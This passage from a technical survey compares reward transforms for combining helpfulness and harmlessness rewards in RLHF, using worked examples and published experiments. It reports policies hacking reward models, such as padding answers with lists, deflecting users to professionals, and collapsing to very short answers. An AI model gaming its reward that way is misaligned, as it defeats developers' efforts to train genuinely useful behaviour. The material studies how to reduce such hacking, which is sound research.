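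$$u(x,y)=\log\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(G_i=1\mid x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The developer still adds rewards, but the total is now the log of the product of the probabilities. In the earlier example, the response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 tied with its rival at 0.45 and 0.99, because adding raw scores multiplies odds and both products are 81. The transformed sums are log(0.81) = −0.21 and log(0.4455) = −0.81. Compared with the tie, the transform raises the balanced response's probability relative to its rival by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and about 395 at β = 0.1.

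*Logical Activation Functions* (2021) explains that adding log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying odds, combines independent pieces of evidence about one claim, as in Bayes' rule. Strong evidence for a claim can then outweigh weak evidence against it. But "this response is helpful" and "this response is harmless" are two claims, so multiplying their odds is the wrong operation. Better evidence that a response is harmless doesn't make it any more helpful.

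Every term of the transformed sum is negative, so the total can't exceed its lowest term. The rival response's total therefore can't exceed log(0.45) = −0.80, however harmless the response becomes. With the raw sum, a high enough harmlessness score would put the rival response ahead.

### Are the judgements independent?

The independence assumption concerns people's differing judgments of one fixed response. It requires that those who find the response helpful be no more or less likely than others to find it harmless. The assumption can still hold if helpful responses are more often harmful, as they are when users ask for dangerous instructions.

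In the data that Wang and colleagues used, each comparison records a preference on either helpfulness or harmlessness, so reward models trained on one criterion each can't be used to estimate how often the same person would approve of a response on both.

Some conclusions hold without assuming independence. If two criteria have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability of meeting both always lies between p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two. This range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for its rival, so the balanced response is more likely to meet both criteria however they are related. For middling responses, the ranking can depend on how the criteria are related. A response with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 could meet both with any probability from 0 to 0.5, while one with 0.3 and 0.99 must lie between 0.29 and 0.30. Under independence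 the first gets 0.25 and ranks lower, but it should rank higher if its two judgements have a correlation above about 0.2.

Correlations of that size are plausible when one judge scores several criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality and each judge's strictness, the judges' sub-scores still correlated at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. Trained human raters also showed it, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59 on English essays, though Sunkavalli warns that such figures depend heavily on the statistical model and the essays.

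If pass/fail judgements on two criteria had a correlation of 0.26, a response with a probability of 0.5 on each would meet both 31.5 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent given by the product. The LSC sum would penalize it somewhat too much. The error can grow with the number of criteria. Ten probabilities of 0.9 have a product of 0.35, but if the criteria all measure nearly the same thing, the true joint probability is close to 0.9.

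When one language model judges several criteria, a developer can reduce the dependence by asking about each criterion in a separate call. For six inexpensive judges in Sunkavalli's study, this lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) use separate calls for the same reason. But separate calls don't remove real overlap in what the criteria measure.

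### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on public data from Anthropic, with 44,000 dialogues for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Each dialogue has two candidate final replies and a human preference between them. The researchers fitted a reward model with 220 million parameters to half of each dataset and trained the policy on the other half. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several KL penalty strengths and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

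The first experiments trained policies on one criterion at a time. Two evaluators judged the results: a much larger reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, and a prompted PaLM 2. Under both, the LSC policies won more often than the raw-reward policies at every KL divergence. The reward model's own scores were also more concentrated for the LSC policies, with fewer very low and very high scores. One would expect this from the slope of the transform, since most of the incentive is to improve poor responses.

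For the combined task, the baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result. When they added the transformed rewards, they kept the weights equal and adjusted the reference rewards instead. A response counted as a win only if the larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both criteria.

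They tested this sum in two ways. One was best-of-k sampling, in which the starting policy writes k responses, up to 191 in these runs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest total, without any training. For a single reward, the LSC transform can't change which response scores highest, because it preserves their order. With two rewards, any difference must therefore come from how the transformed sum trades one against the other. The LSC sum had a higher joint win rate than the best weighted sum, which is good evidence for the logical-AND effect.

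With PPO, the LSC sum also beat the baseline at low KL divergence, where the policy had little room to exploit errors in the reward models. At high divergence the gap grew much larger because the baseline's joint win rate fell. The baseline policy had learned to score very high on harmlessness, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight of 0.4, and then exploited the helpfulness model harder to keep its helpfulness score up. Training on the sum of the raw rewards made this exploitation worse than training on either reward alone. At a KL divergence of about 14, the baseline's responses tended to score high on one reward and low on the other, while the LSC policy's two scores were more often similar.

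The definition of a win favours LSC, because a win is exactly the event whose probability the transform maximizes. A developer who would accept a small loss of helpfulness for a large gain in harmlessness would judge the policies differently. The larger reward model also shares its training data with the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared LSC only with a weighted sum of raw scores, not with separately standardized rewards, ranks or a minimum.

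They also counted two shortcuts that raise scores without improving the answers much. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote more lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told the user to consult a professional. The researchers found the second shortcut by looking for recurring topics in a raw-reward policy's responses, and then searched for words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". Both shortcuts were less common after training with LSC. The word search also counts cases where a doctor is the right person to ask, but this affects both the raw-reward and LSC policies.

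### Neither half works alone

In an ablation on helpfulness, subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid gave the same results as using the raw reward. This is expected, because the reference reward is constant for each prompt.

Applying the log-sigmoid without centering worked worse than training on the raw reward. This sets the reference reward to zero for every prompt, although the zero point of a Bradley–Terry model is arbitrary. If all the scores for one prompt lie around 6, the slope of the log-sigmoid there is 0.0025, so improving even the worst of those responses barely raises the transformed reward. If they lie around −6, the transform leaves them almost unchanged.

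Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, got a fixed threshold of zero to work with a different function. They borrowed its shape from economists' models of consumption, in which the first loaf of bread matters far more than the hundredth. Their best version multiplies scores below the threshold by 2 and replaces a score r above it with log(r + 1). They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward. Their logarithm flattens much more slowly than the log-sigmoid, which may be why a badly placed threshold did less damage. At a score of 6, its slope is still 0.14, nearly 60 times that of the log-sigmoid.

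They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same Anthropic data and used a larger Gemma model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each version to a model trained on the plain sum, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Slope below threshold | Above threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 1 | Logarithm | 0.57 | 0.27 |
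| 2 | Unchanged | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Removing the logarithm slightly reduced harmlessness and somewhat increased helpfulness. Removing the steeper slope for low scores nearly halved the helpfulness figure, because the model began to avoid answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that penalizing bad responses matters more than discounting good ones. But this drop in helpfulness is hard to explain from the shape of the function, since flattening the harmlessness reward should, if anything, make evasive answers less rewarding. The result is therefore weak evidence about which half of a transform like LSC matters more.

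### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the predicted probability that a response beats a reference response, averaged over M references:

$$u(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m^{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The references are samples from the model before reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues used ten per prompt, but one worked about as well. Replacing the sigmoid with a step from 0 to 1 would turn PAR into Balashankar and colleagues' calibrated reward. A response that barely beats a reference would then score 1 against it, rather than just over 0.5 as in PAR.

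Fu and colleagues choose the sigmoid because it is bounded, rises fastest near the reference and then levels off. They argue that very large rewards make prediction harder for the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict how much reward a partial response will eventually earn. Bad predictions then produce erratic updates to the policy. Their training curves do show a smaller and steadier critic loss with PAR. They also prove a bound on the variance of the critic's prediction target, but at the discount factor of 0.999 used in their experiments, this bound equals one million, which is far too loose to explain the curves.

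A second argument comes from comparing the predicted preference with an independent judge's. As training went on, the judge's preference for the policy rose with the reward model's prediction until the prediction reached about 0.8, then fell as the prediction kept rising. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a reward only 1.4 points above the reference, where the slope of the sigmoid is still 64 percent of its maximum. PAR therefore slows the policy's rise past 0.8 but doesn't stop it.

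The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chat responses. The table shows how often the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred each trained model to a baseline on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test instructions, corrected for response length.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
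| Min-max over running values | 67.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% |
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Running standardization | near 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, PAR leads its rivals by at least 5 percentage points, but on this measure it leads min-max by 3.8.

The failure of standardization in this table is only weak evidence about the per-prompt z-scores discussed earlier. Fu and colleagues subtracted a running mean and divided by a running standard deviation, both computed across prompts. At any moment, this applies the same linear formula to every prompt, and its only effect is to multiply the KL penalty by the running standard deviation. Running standardization is therefore close to using the raw reward, and both collapsed.

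Min-max scaling is also linear. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so it acts like a raw reward with its KL penalty multiplied by that range. Fu and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.005, which min-max scaling would effectively raise to 0.1 if scores spanned 20 points. In a separate test with the raw reward, they found that increasing the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. Much of the gap between 0.1 percent and 67.0 percent may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which is unrelated to the sigmoid's shape.

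The sigmoid's shape does seem to help. PAR and the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.1 reached similar reward-model scores, but the judge preferred PAR's responses. PAR also kept its win rate through a second pass over the data, while min-max's win rate declined. In the PAR paper's ablations, centering without a sigmoid and a sigmoid without centering were both much worse than PAR, which agrees with the ablations by Wang and colleagues.

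In later experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero when it was trained with PPO on the raw reward, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. With PAR, Gemma2-9B stayed stable and Llama3.1-8B kept a win rate above 0.6. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse under either reward, and PAR brought it no clear benefit. Two of the researchers also rated 200 of the comparisons made with Gemma2-2B. One preferred the PAR policy's response to the reference in 70.0 percent of cases and the other in 71.5 percent, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 percent.

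Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so it matters less when the developer stops training. The scores in the table come from policies at the end of training, and the raw reward's 0.1 percent comes from a policy that had already broken down.

### Why the two papers rank the log-sigmoid differently

Both papers find LSC better than the raw reward, by 47.5 points in Fu and colleagues' table, but they disagree about how good it is. The most likely reason is that they set the KL penalty differently. Wang and colleagues varied it and compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Fu and colleagues used the same coefficient for every transform.

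A given penalty coefficient restrains the policy less with LSC than with the plain sigmoid. Two points below the reference, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.88 and the plain sigmoid 0.10, so LSC pushes the policy more than eight times as hard against the same penalty. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used coefficients between about 0.02 and 0.14 with LSC, 4 to 28 times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues later used. The reward models differ, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but Fu and colleagues probably tested LSC with too weak a penalty.

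Their version of LSC also centers on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, whereas PAR averages over individual reference responses. A higher reference puts more responses on the steep part of the curve, and the 85th percentile is Wang and colleagues' setting for a single reward. Finally, LSC has no lower bound. A response 10 points below the reference gets −10, and such values make the critic harder to train, for the reasons Fu and colleagues give. Their comparison changes all of these at once, so a developer can't tell from it whether to take the logarithm.

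It also leaves out why LSC adds rewards. Fu and colleagues train on a single reward model in every run. If a developer added PAR rewards for several criteria, the total would be the expected number of criteria on which the response beats its reference. This holds even if the criteria aren't independent, but the total lets a high reward on one criterion make up for a low reward on another.

### A case for an even sharper threshold

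Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study which reward a developer should optimize to get a high average score on the original reward model. The reward they optimize must lie between 0 and a bound B, which limits how far the policy can move. They prove that the best such reward for each prompt is a step function that gives 0 to responses whose original score is below a threshold and B to those above it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average original score.

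Raising the substitute reward of one response makes that response more probable and all others less probable. This raises the average score only if the response scores above the current average. Every response above the average should therefore get the maximum substitute reward, and every response below it the minimum.

A step makes tiny differences near the threshold decisive, so in practice they soften it to B·σ(α(r − m)), a sigmoid centered on the prompt-specific threshold m, with steepness set by α. In their experiments, they steered a finished model's choice of words instead of training it, and set each prompt's threshold from ten sampled responses. They standardized scores over those ten responses, so this is a closer test of per-prompt standardization than Fu and colleagues' table.

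The sigmoid reached the highest average reward in all six settings that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-8B on prompts from Reddit, one decoding method scored 3.37 with the sigmoid, 3.10 with raw rewards, 3.09 with min-max and 2.65 with standardization, against 2.95 for the unmodified model. GPT-4 rated the sigmoid's responses better than or tied with those from standardization in about 67 percent of comparisons. But the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best for raw rewards and used it for every transform. Standardized scores have a different spread and might have done better at another strength. These tests, too, involve one reward at a time.

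### Differences that saturation hides

Both transforms give nearly equal rewards to responses far above the reference. A response 4 points above it can gain at most 0.02 from further improvement. This is usually what a developer wants for a requirement such as harmlessness, but it is a drawback if better answers remain possible and the reward model can still distinguish them.

The plain sigmoid also shrinks differences far below the reference to almost nothing. Improving a response from 8 to 6 points below the reference adds 0.002 to the sigmoid and 2.0 to the log-sigmoid. If the policy starts out very bad at a criterion, the plain sigmoid therefore barely rewards early improvement. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same contrast for rewards based on the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. If that probability starts near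 zero, using it as the reward produces no learning, but using its logarithm does.

On the other hand, ignoring hopeless responses limits the damage from a reward model that gives a few acceptable responses far too low a score. Under LSC, a mistaken score of −20 on one criterion lowers the response's total by about 20 points, and even high scores on the other criteria can't make up for that.

The effect of saturation also depends on how the training algorithm computes advantages. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, tried the sigmoid of a reward without centering it on a reference, and most values were close to 0 or 1. It computed advantages by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages nearly vanished and training stalled. It went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages.

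GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which can undo the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their sigmoids are nearly equal, at 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. Standardizing the group turns them into advantages of −1.42, 0.04, 0.59 and 0.79, about as large as in any other group. The log-sigmoid gives almost the same advantages. This may be one reason why PAR helped less when Fu and colleagues used GRPO. With Llama3.1-8B, the raw reward's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while PAR's also fell but ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward's final win rate was slightly higher than PAR's, at 0.84 against 0.81.

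With several criteria, the flattening is preserved if the transformed rewards are added before they are standardized. In the same group, the transformed helpfulness rewards differ by at most 0.02. If the transformed harmlessness rewards differ by 1 or more, the total depends mostly on harmlessness, and standardizing the total doesn't change that. Standardizing each transformed reward separately, as in GDPO, would scale the helpfulness differences up to match the harmlessness differences, so a criterion that every response already meets would have as much influence as one that most of them fail.

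## Choosing the responses that set the scale

All these transforms measure a response against other responses to the same prompt. Developers can take them from three places.

| Comparison responses | Used by | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's current group | MO-GRPO, GDPO, GOPO | None if the algorithm already samples groups | No fixed standard |
| Samples from the frozen starting model | InfAlign, PAR, LSC for helpfulness | 1 to 100 responses per prompt, written and scored once | The policy can outgrow them |
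| A fixed reply, such as a refusal | LSC for harmlessness | One score per prompt | Few criteria have a suitable reply |

When Wang and colleagues trained on the harmlessness reward alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" to set the scale. No stock reply is good enough to serve as a standard for helpfulness, so for that reward they used responses sampled from the starting model.

### Prompts on which every response fails

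Suppose one prompt asks for dangerous instructions and all three sampled responses provide them, with harmlessness scores of −8, −7 and −6. On another prompt, three harmless responses score 4, 5 and 6. A refusal would score 1 on either prompt.

| Transform | Three harmful responses | Three harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| GOPO rank | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Calibrated against the refusal | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
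| Sigmoid, centered on the refusal | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0009 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the refusal | −9.00, −8.00, −7.00 | −0.05, −0.02, −0.01 |

Group ranks, like z-scores, are the same for both prompts. Comparing each response with the refusal keeps an absolute threshold. The log-sigmoid leaves a 2-point gap in harmlessness at 2 points among the harmful responses but shrinks it to 0.04 among the harmless ones. When harmlessness is added to helpfulness, it therefore matters most where the responses are harmful.

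Samples from the starting model provide this threshold only if some of them are good. If that model also complied with the dangerous request and its median score was −7, the response that scored −6 would have a predicted probability of 0.73 of beating the reference.

Even with a good reference, GRPO subtracts the group's mean afterwards. If harmlessness is the only reward, the harmful response at −6 still gets a positive advantage. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, change the number that GRPO subtracts. They use the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher:

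$$A_j=r_j-\max\big(r_{\min},\ \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

If the threshold is the refusal's score of 1, the harmful responses get −9, −8 and −7, while the harmless ones still get −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting the threshold alone would give every harmless response a positive advantage, which would leave little pressure to improve further. Garg and colleagues suggest a threshold near the score at which a well-calibrated grader would start to classify responses as correct, and near the average reward on prompts of medium difficulty. A Bradley–Terry reward model's offset varies from prompt to prompt, so a single threshold for all prompts doesn't suit it, but the score of a fixed reply to each prompt would.

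Each 8B model was trained to judge solutions to either coding or mathematics problems. Models trained on code with this method did better on mathematics than models trained on code with GRPO. Models trained on mathematics with this method also did better on code than those trained on mathematics with GRPO.

The change affects training less than the signs of the advantages suggest. If every group for a prompt falls below the threshold, the method always subtracts the same constant, which has no effect on the average policy gradient, so on average training still moves probability from the worst responses to the less bad ones. Individual updates do differ, because they lower the probability of every sampled response and so leave more for responses the policy didn't sample, such as refusals.

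Pass/fail rewards avoid reinforcing the least bad response, but they provide no signal when every response gets the same mark. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason GRPO began to work only with a larger set of prompts, but doesn't report how many groups had zero advantage.

When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the known correct answer, which gets a positive advantage while the sampled answers get negative ones. A developer could add a refusal to the harmful group in the same way. The z-scores would become −0.73, −0.49 and −0.24 for the harmful responses and 1.47 for the refusal. With ranks, the least harmful response would still get a positive advantage of 0.67, because it comes second of four.

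Groups in which every answer fails do the most damage when a second reward gives the failures different scores. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5B model on school mathematics problems with 1 point for a correct answer, minus up to 0.3 points for length. When every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest one scored highest. Over four runs, 40 steps of GRPO reduced average accuracy from about 71.5 percent to 8.0 percent and shortened the answers to a few tokens. Ignoring groups with identical total rewards didn't help (4.0 percent), because the length penalty made the totals differ. Accuracy was 75.4 percent when training ignored groups in which all answers were wrong or all were right.

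Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, as in Wang's ALFWorld runs. In one of Yu's examples, it raises the advantages in an all-fail group from about ±0.12 to ±1.4. A single run without the division or any filter ended at 71.8 percent accuracy.

The harm also depends on what the second reward favours. Accuracy didn't collapse when Yu rewarded longer wrong answers or correctly formatted ones, though each test was also a single run. Unlike very short answers, padded or formatted ones keep the solution.

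### When the policy outgrows its reference

A frozen reference causes the opposite problem once the policy has improved a lot. Most responses then lie on the flat part of the sigmoid or at the ceiling of the calibrated reward. Further improvement barely raises the reward, while the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Comparing responses within the current group avoids this, because the standard rises as the policy improves.

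Saturation can be useful. Fu and colleagues suggest treating a plateau in the PAR reward as a sign to stop training, because the policy in their experiments still had a high win rate when the plateau began. When several criteria are summed and the policy scores well above the reference for one criterion, that criterion loses influence and training concentrates on the others.

If better responses are still possible, a developer can sample new references from the improved policy. This requires another round of sampling and scoring. It also resets the average calibrated reward to about 0.5, so rewards from before and after the change aren't comparable.

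A reference can also be too high. If the reference is a refusal that outscores nearly every other response on harmlessness, the log-sigmoid barely flattens the rewards, and training works much as it would on the raw rewards.

### Estimating a reference percentile

Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and computed the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They then trained two models to predict these two numbers from the prompt alone. The reference reward is

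$$r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)=\hat m(x)+s\,\hat d(x),$$

where m̂ and d̂ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and s selects the percentile. If the scores follow a normal distribution, s = 0 gives the median, s = 0.7 roughly the 75th percentile and s = 1.04 the 85th. The same two models provide any percentile, even for prompts without sampled responses.

The normal distribution fits poorly when the starting model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. If 30 percent of its responses score −4 and 70 percent score 2, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 2.75. The formula puts the 85th percentile at 3.06, but it is actually 2, the highest score any of these responses gets. A developer who has samples for every training prompt can take the percentile directly from them.

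Wang and colleagues want the reference to be a good response that the model can achieve, in a range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. For helpfulness alone, they chose the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses.

They chose lower references for sums because, they argue, improving two criteria at once is harder, so the model is less likely to saturate either reward too early. In best-of-k sampling, they used the median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The percentiles match because equal weights had worked best for the sum of raw rewards. With PPO, the best raw sum gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so they raised its reference to the 75th percentile. A higher reference delays saturation, which gives a criterion more influence, much as a larger weight would. They expect that further tuning could improve these settings.

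### How many samples a quantile needs

Calibrated rewards depend on the whole set of stored responses, and a small set estimates them badly. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error. For one prompt and K reference responses, with probability at least 1 − δ, no response's estimated calibrated reward is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.14 for K = 100, 0.17 for K = 64 and 0.48 for K = 8. Halving the bound takes four times as many samples. With eight references, a response that truly beats half of the starting model's responses could get almost any calibrated reward between 0 and 1.

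This bound covers the worst error over all possible responses. For a single response at the true median, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 references and 0.18 with eight. Sampling error can't reverse the order of two responses, since both are compared with the same references, but it changes the distance between them, which matters once the developer adds a second criterion.

An unlucky set of stored references would distort the rewards for its prompt in the same way on every pass through the data, and Balashankar and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 80 passes. A freshly sampled group also has sampling error, and Garg and colleagues point out that its mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time. But those errors vary from one pass to the next, so they partly average out.

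With one reference response, a calibrated reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, while a sigmoid still reflects how far a response's reward is above or below the reference's. This is probably why PAR can work with a single reference. But when rewards are added, an unusually high or low reference reward would also change how much each criterion counts.

### How an irrelevant response can change the winner

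When the current group of responses sets the scale, the comparison between two responses can depend on a third. Suppose response X scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and response Y scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The next table shows the sum of GOPO's rank advantages when the group also includes a response Z.

| Z's helpfulness and harmlessness | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
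| No third response | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

Z never has the highest total, but its position determines whether X or Y does. X gains an extra place over Y if Z falls between them on helpfulness, and Y gains one over X if Z falls between them on harmlessness. Over many groups, X therefore has the higher average total if the policy's other responses fall between the two more often on helpfulness than on harmlessness. Which of the two has the higher average can change during training, even though their scores stay the same.

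Z-scores have the same weakness, and they also depend on how bad Z is. If Z scores 2 and 0, X's z-scores add up to 0.78 and Y's to 0.09. Lowering Z's harmlessness to −20 changes these totals to 1.50 and −0.35. The lower score increases the standard deviation of harmlessness, so Y's 2-point lead there counts for less.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found the same problem in *variance voting*. They studied an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory i scores the available actions, and the agent takes the action a with the highest total

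$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{q_i(a)-\bar q_i}{d_i}.$$

Here qᵢ(a) is theory i's score for action a in the current situation, q̄ᵢ is its mean score over all the actions, and pᵢ is the agent's degree of belief in the theory. To get the standard deviation dᵢ, Ecoffet and Lehman compute the variance over the actions in each situation, average it over situations and take the square root. The formula is a weighted sum of z-scores, with theories in place of reward models and actions in place of responses, but each theory's standard deviation is the same in every situation.

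Ecoffet and Lehman tested it on a trolley problem in a simple grid world. A runaway trolley will hit N people unless the agent switches it to a track where it hits one. Under the utilitarian theory, doing nothing scores −N and switching scores −1. Under the deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes, they score 0 and −1. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but in many cases adding it changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing.

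A simplified calculation, in which N varies evenly from 1 to 10, shows why. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 2.6 to 140, a factor of 54, but raises that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to 4.5, a factor of 9. With ten people on the track and equal belief in both theories, the utilitarian preference for switching outweighs the deontological objection by 3.5 to 2.0 without doomsday. Adding doomsday shrinks the preference to 0.06 and the objection to 0.22, so the objection prevails.

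Ecoffet and Lehman relate this to Arrow's theorem in voting theory. Under the theorem, if a deterministic voting rule never picks an option when every voter prefers another, and ignores irrelevant alternatives, then one voter must decide everything. Variance voting meets the first condition, so it must violate the second. They considered deleting options that every theory rejects, but a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring that option back, even if the agent gave that theory very little credence. A developer who drops terrible responses from a group before standardizing has the same problem if one reward model scores them highly.

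Scales that don't depend on the current group avoid the problem. If stored references or a fixed reply set the scale, adding Z to the group doesn't change the transformed rewards of X and Y. Fixed means and standard deviations also keep X and Y in the same order whatever else is in the group, and they worked almost as well as per-group ones in Ichihara and colleagues' translation task. The developer still has to choose the references or constants, and a different choice could reverse the order of X and Y.

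## Which transforms favour responses that meet every criterion

Adding the transformed rewards lets a high one make up for a low one, to a degree that depends on the transform. A developer who wants answers that are both helpful and harmless needs to know how much extra helpfulness would make up for a harmful answer.

### A test for compensation

Suppose a response meets criterion j, meaning it scores above the reference reward, but fails criterion i. If its score on i drops slightly, the exchange rate between the two criteria is how many points it must gain on j per point lost on i to keep the total unchanged. A high rate discourages further losses on the failing criterion because offsetting them requires a large gain on the other.

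If the total is a weighted sum of transformed scores, w₁u₁(r₁) + … + wₙuₙ(rₙ), the rate is a ratio of slopes:

$$\frac{\text{points gained on } j}{\text{points lost on } i}=\frac{w_i\,u_i'(r_i)}{w_j\,u_j'(r_j)}.$$

The weights below are equal. The formula describes small changes. If a loss is large, the reward on j may be unable to rise far enough to offset it, because some transforms have a ceiling.

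Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize plain sums because one extremely low score can reduce the total as much as several mildly low ones, and because improvement on a satisfied criterion counts as much as improvement on an unsatisfied one. Both problems arise because a plain sum trades criteria off at a fixed rate, regardless of how well the response already meets each one.

### The rate for each transform

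With raw scores every slope is 1, so a one-point gain on one reward always makes up for a one-point loss on another. With z-scores, if the group's means and standard deviations are held fixed, the slope is 1/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i in the group. It then takes sⱼ/sᵢ points of reward j to make up for one point lost on reward i. Both rates are the same whether the response is slightly or extremely harmful, and neither transform has a ceiling when the means and standard deviations are fixed.

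Even when each point of score adds the same amount to the sum, meeting one criterion can add more than meeting another. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 5, meeting the first adds four times as much to an equally weighted sum. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so meeting some criteria added much more than meeting others.

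Fan and colleagues used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have, to rescale each criterion so that all gains were equal. This lowered the share of groups in entirely correct order from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. They attribute the drop partly to dividing by small gains, which magnifies the judge's errors on those criteria, much as dividing by a small standard deviation does. Unequal gains did cause mistakes, though. The raw scores correctly ordered 99.0 percent of pairs in which the imbalance favoured the better response, but 86.4 percent of those in which it favoured the worse one.

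With Choi and colleagues' ranks, gaining one place on one reward always makes up for losing one place on another. How many points a place is worth depends on the other responses' scores. A response that is 6 points ahead of the next one can drop 5 points without losing a place, while another may lose a place by dropping 0.01 points. Ranks also have a ceiling, so a response in third place on j can climb only two places and make up for at most two lost places on i.

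The log-sigmoid's rate depends on how well the response does on each criterion. Write p for the probability of beating the reference, σ(r − r_ref). The slope of log σ is 1 − p, so the rate is

$$\frac{1-p_i}{1-p_j}.$$

As pⱼ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the rate grows without limit. The plain sigmoid has slope p(1 − p), so its rate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). The table shows how many points gained on the met criterion make up for one point lost on the failing one.

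| Failing criterion, pᵢ | Met criterion, pⱼ | Z-scores, equal spread | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.98 | 1 | 49 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.17 |

In the last row, under the plain sigmoid, a gain of a sixth of a point on the met criterion offsets a further one-point loss on the badly failed one. Under the log-sigmoid, offsetting that loss takes a gain of more than eight points.

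The log-sigmoid also limits the total loss on one criterion that a gain on another can offset. Raising pⱼ to 1 adds only −log pⱼ to the sum, which offsets a fall in pᵢ to pᵢpⱼ but no lower. If pᵢ = 0.5 and pⱼ = 0.9, no improvement on criterion j can offset a fall in pᵢ below 0.45. With the plain sigmoid, the limit is 0.40.

This protection disappears when a response fails both criteria badly. The log-sigmoid's slope is then close to 1 for both scores, so a gain on one criterion offsets an equal loss on the other almost exactly, as it does with raw scores.

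Maura-Rivero and colleagues' function is less strict than the log-sigmoid. Its slope is 1/(t + 1) at t points above the threshold and 2 below it. Suppose a developer transforms two rewards this way, and a response scores 7 points above one threshold and just below the other. Offsetting a small drop in the second score then takes a rise about 16 times as large in the first. But the function is logarithmic above the threshold and has no upper limit, so a high enough score can still outweigh a failure.

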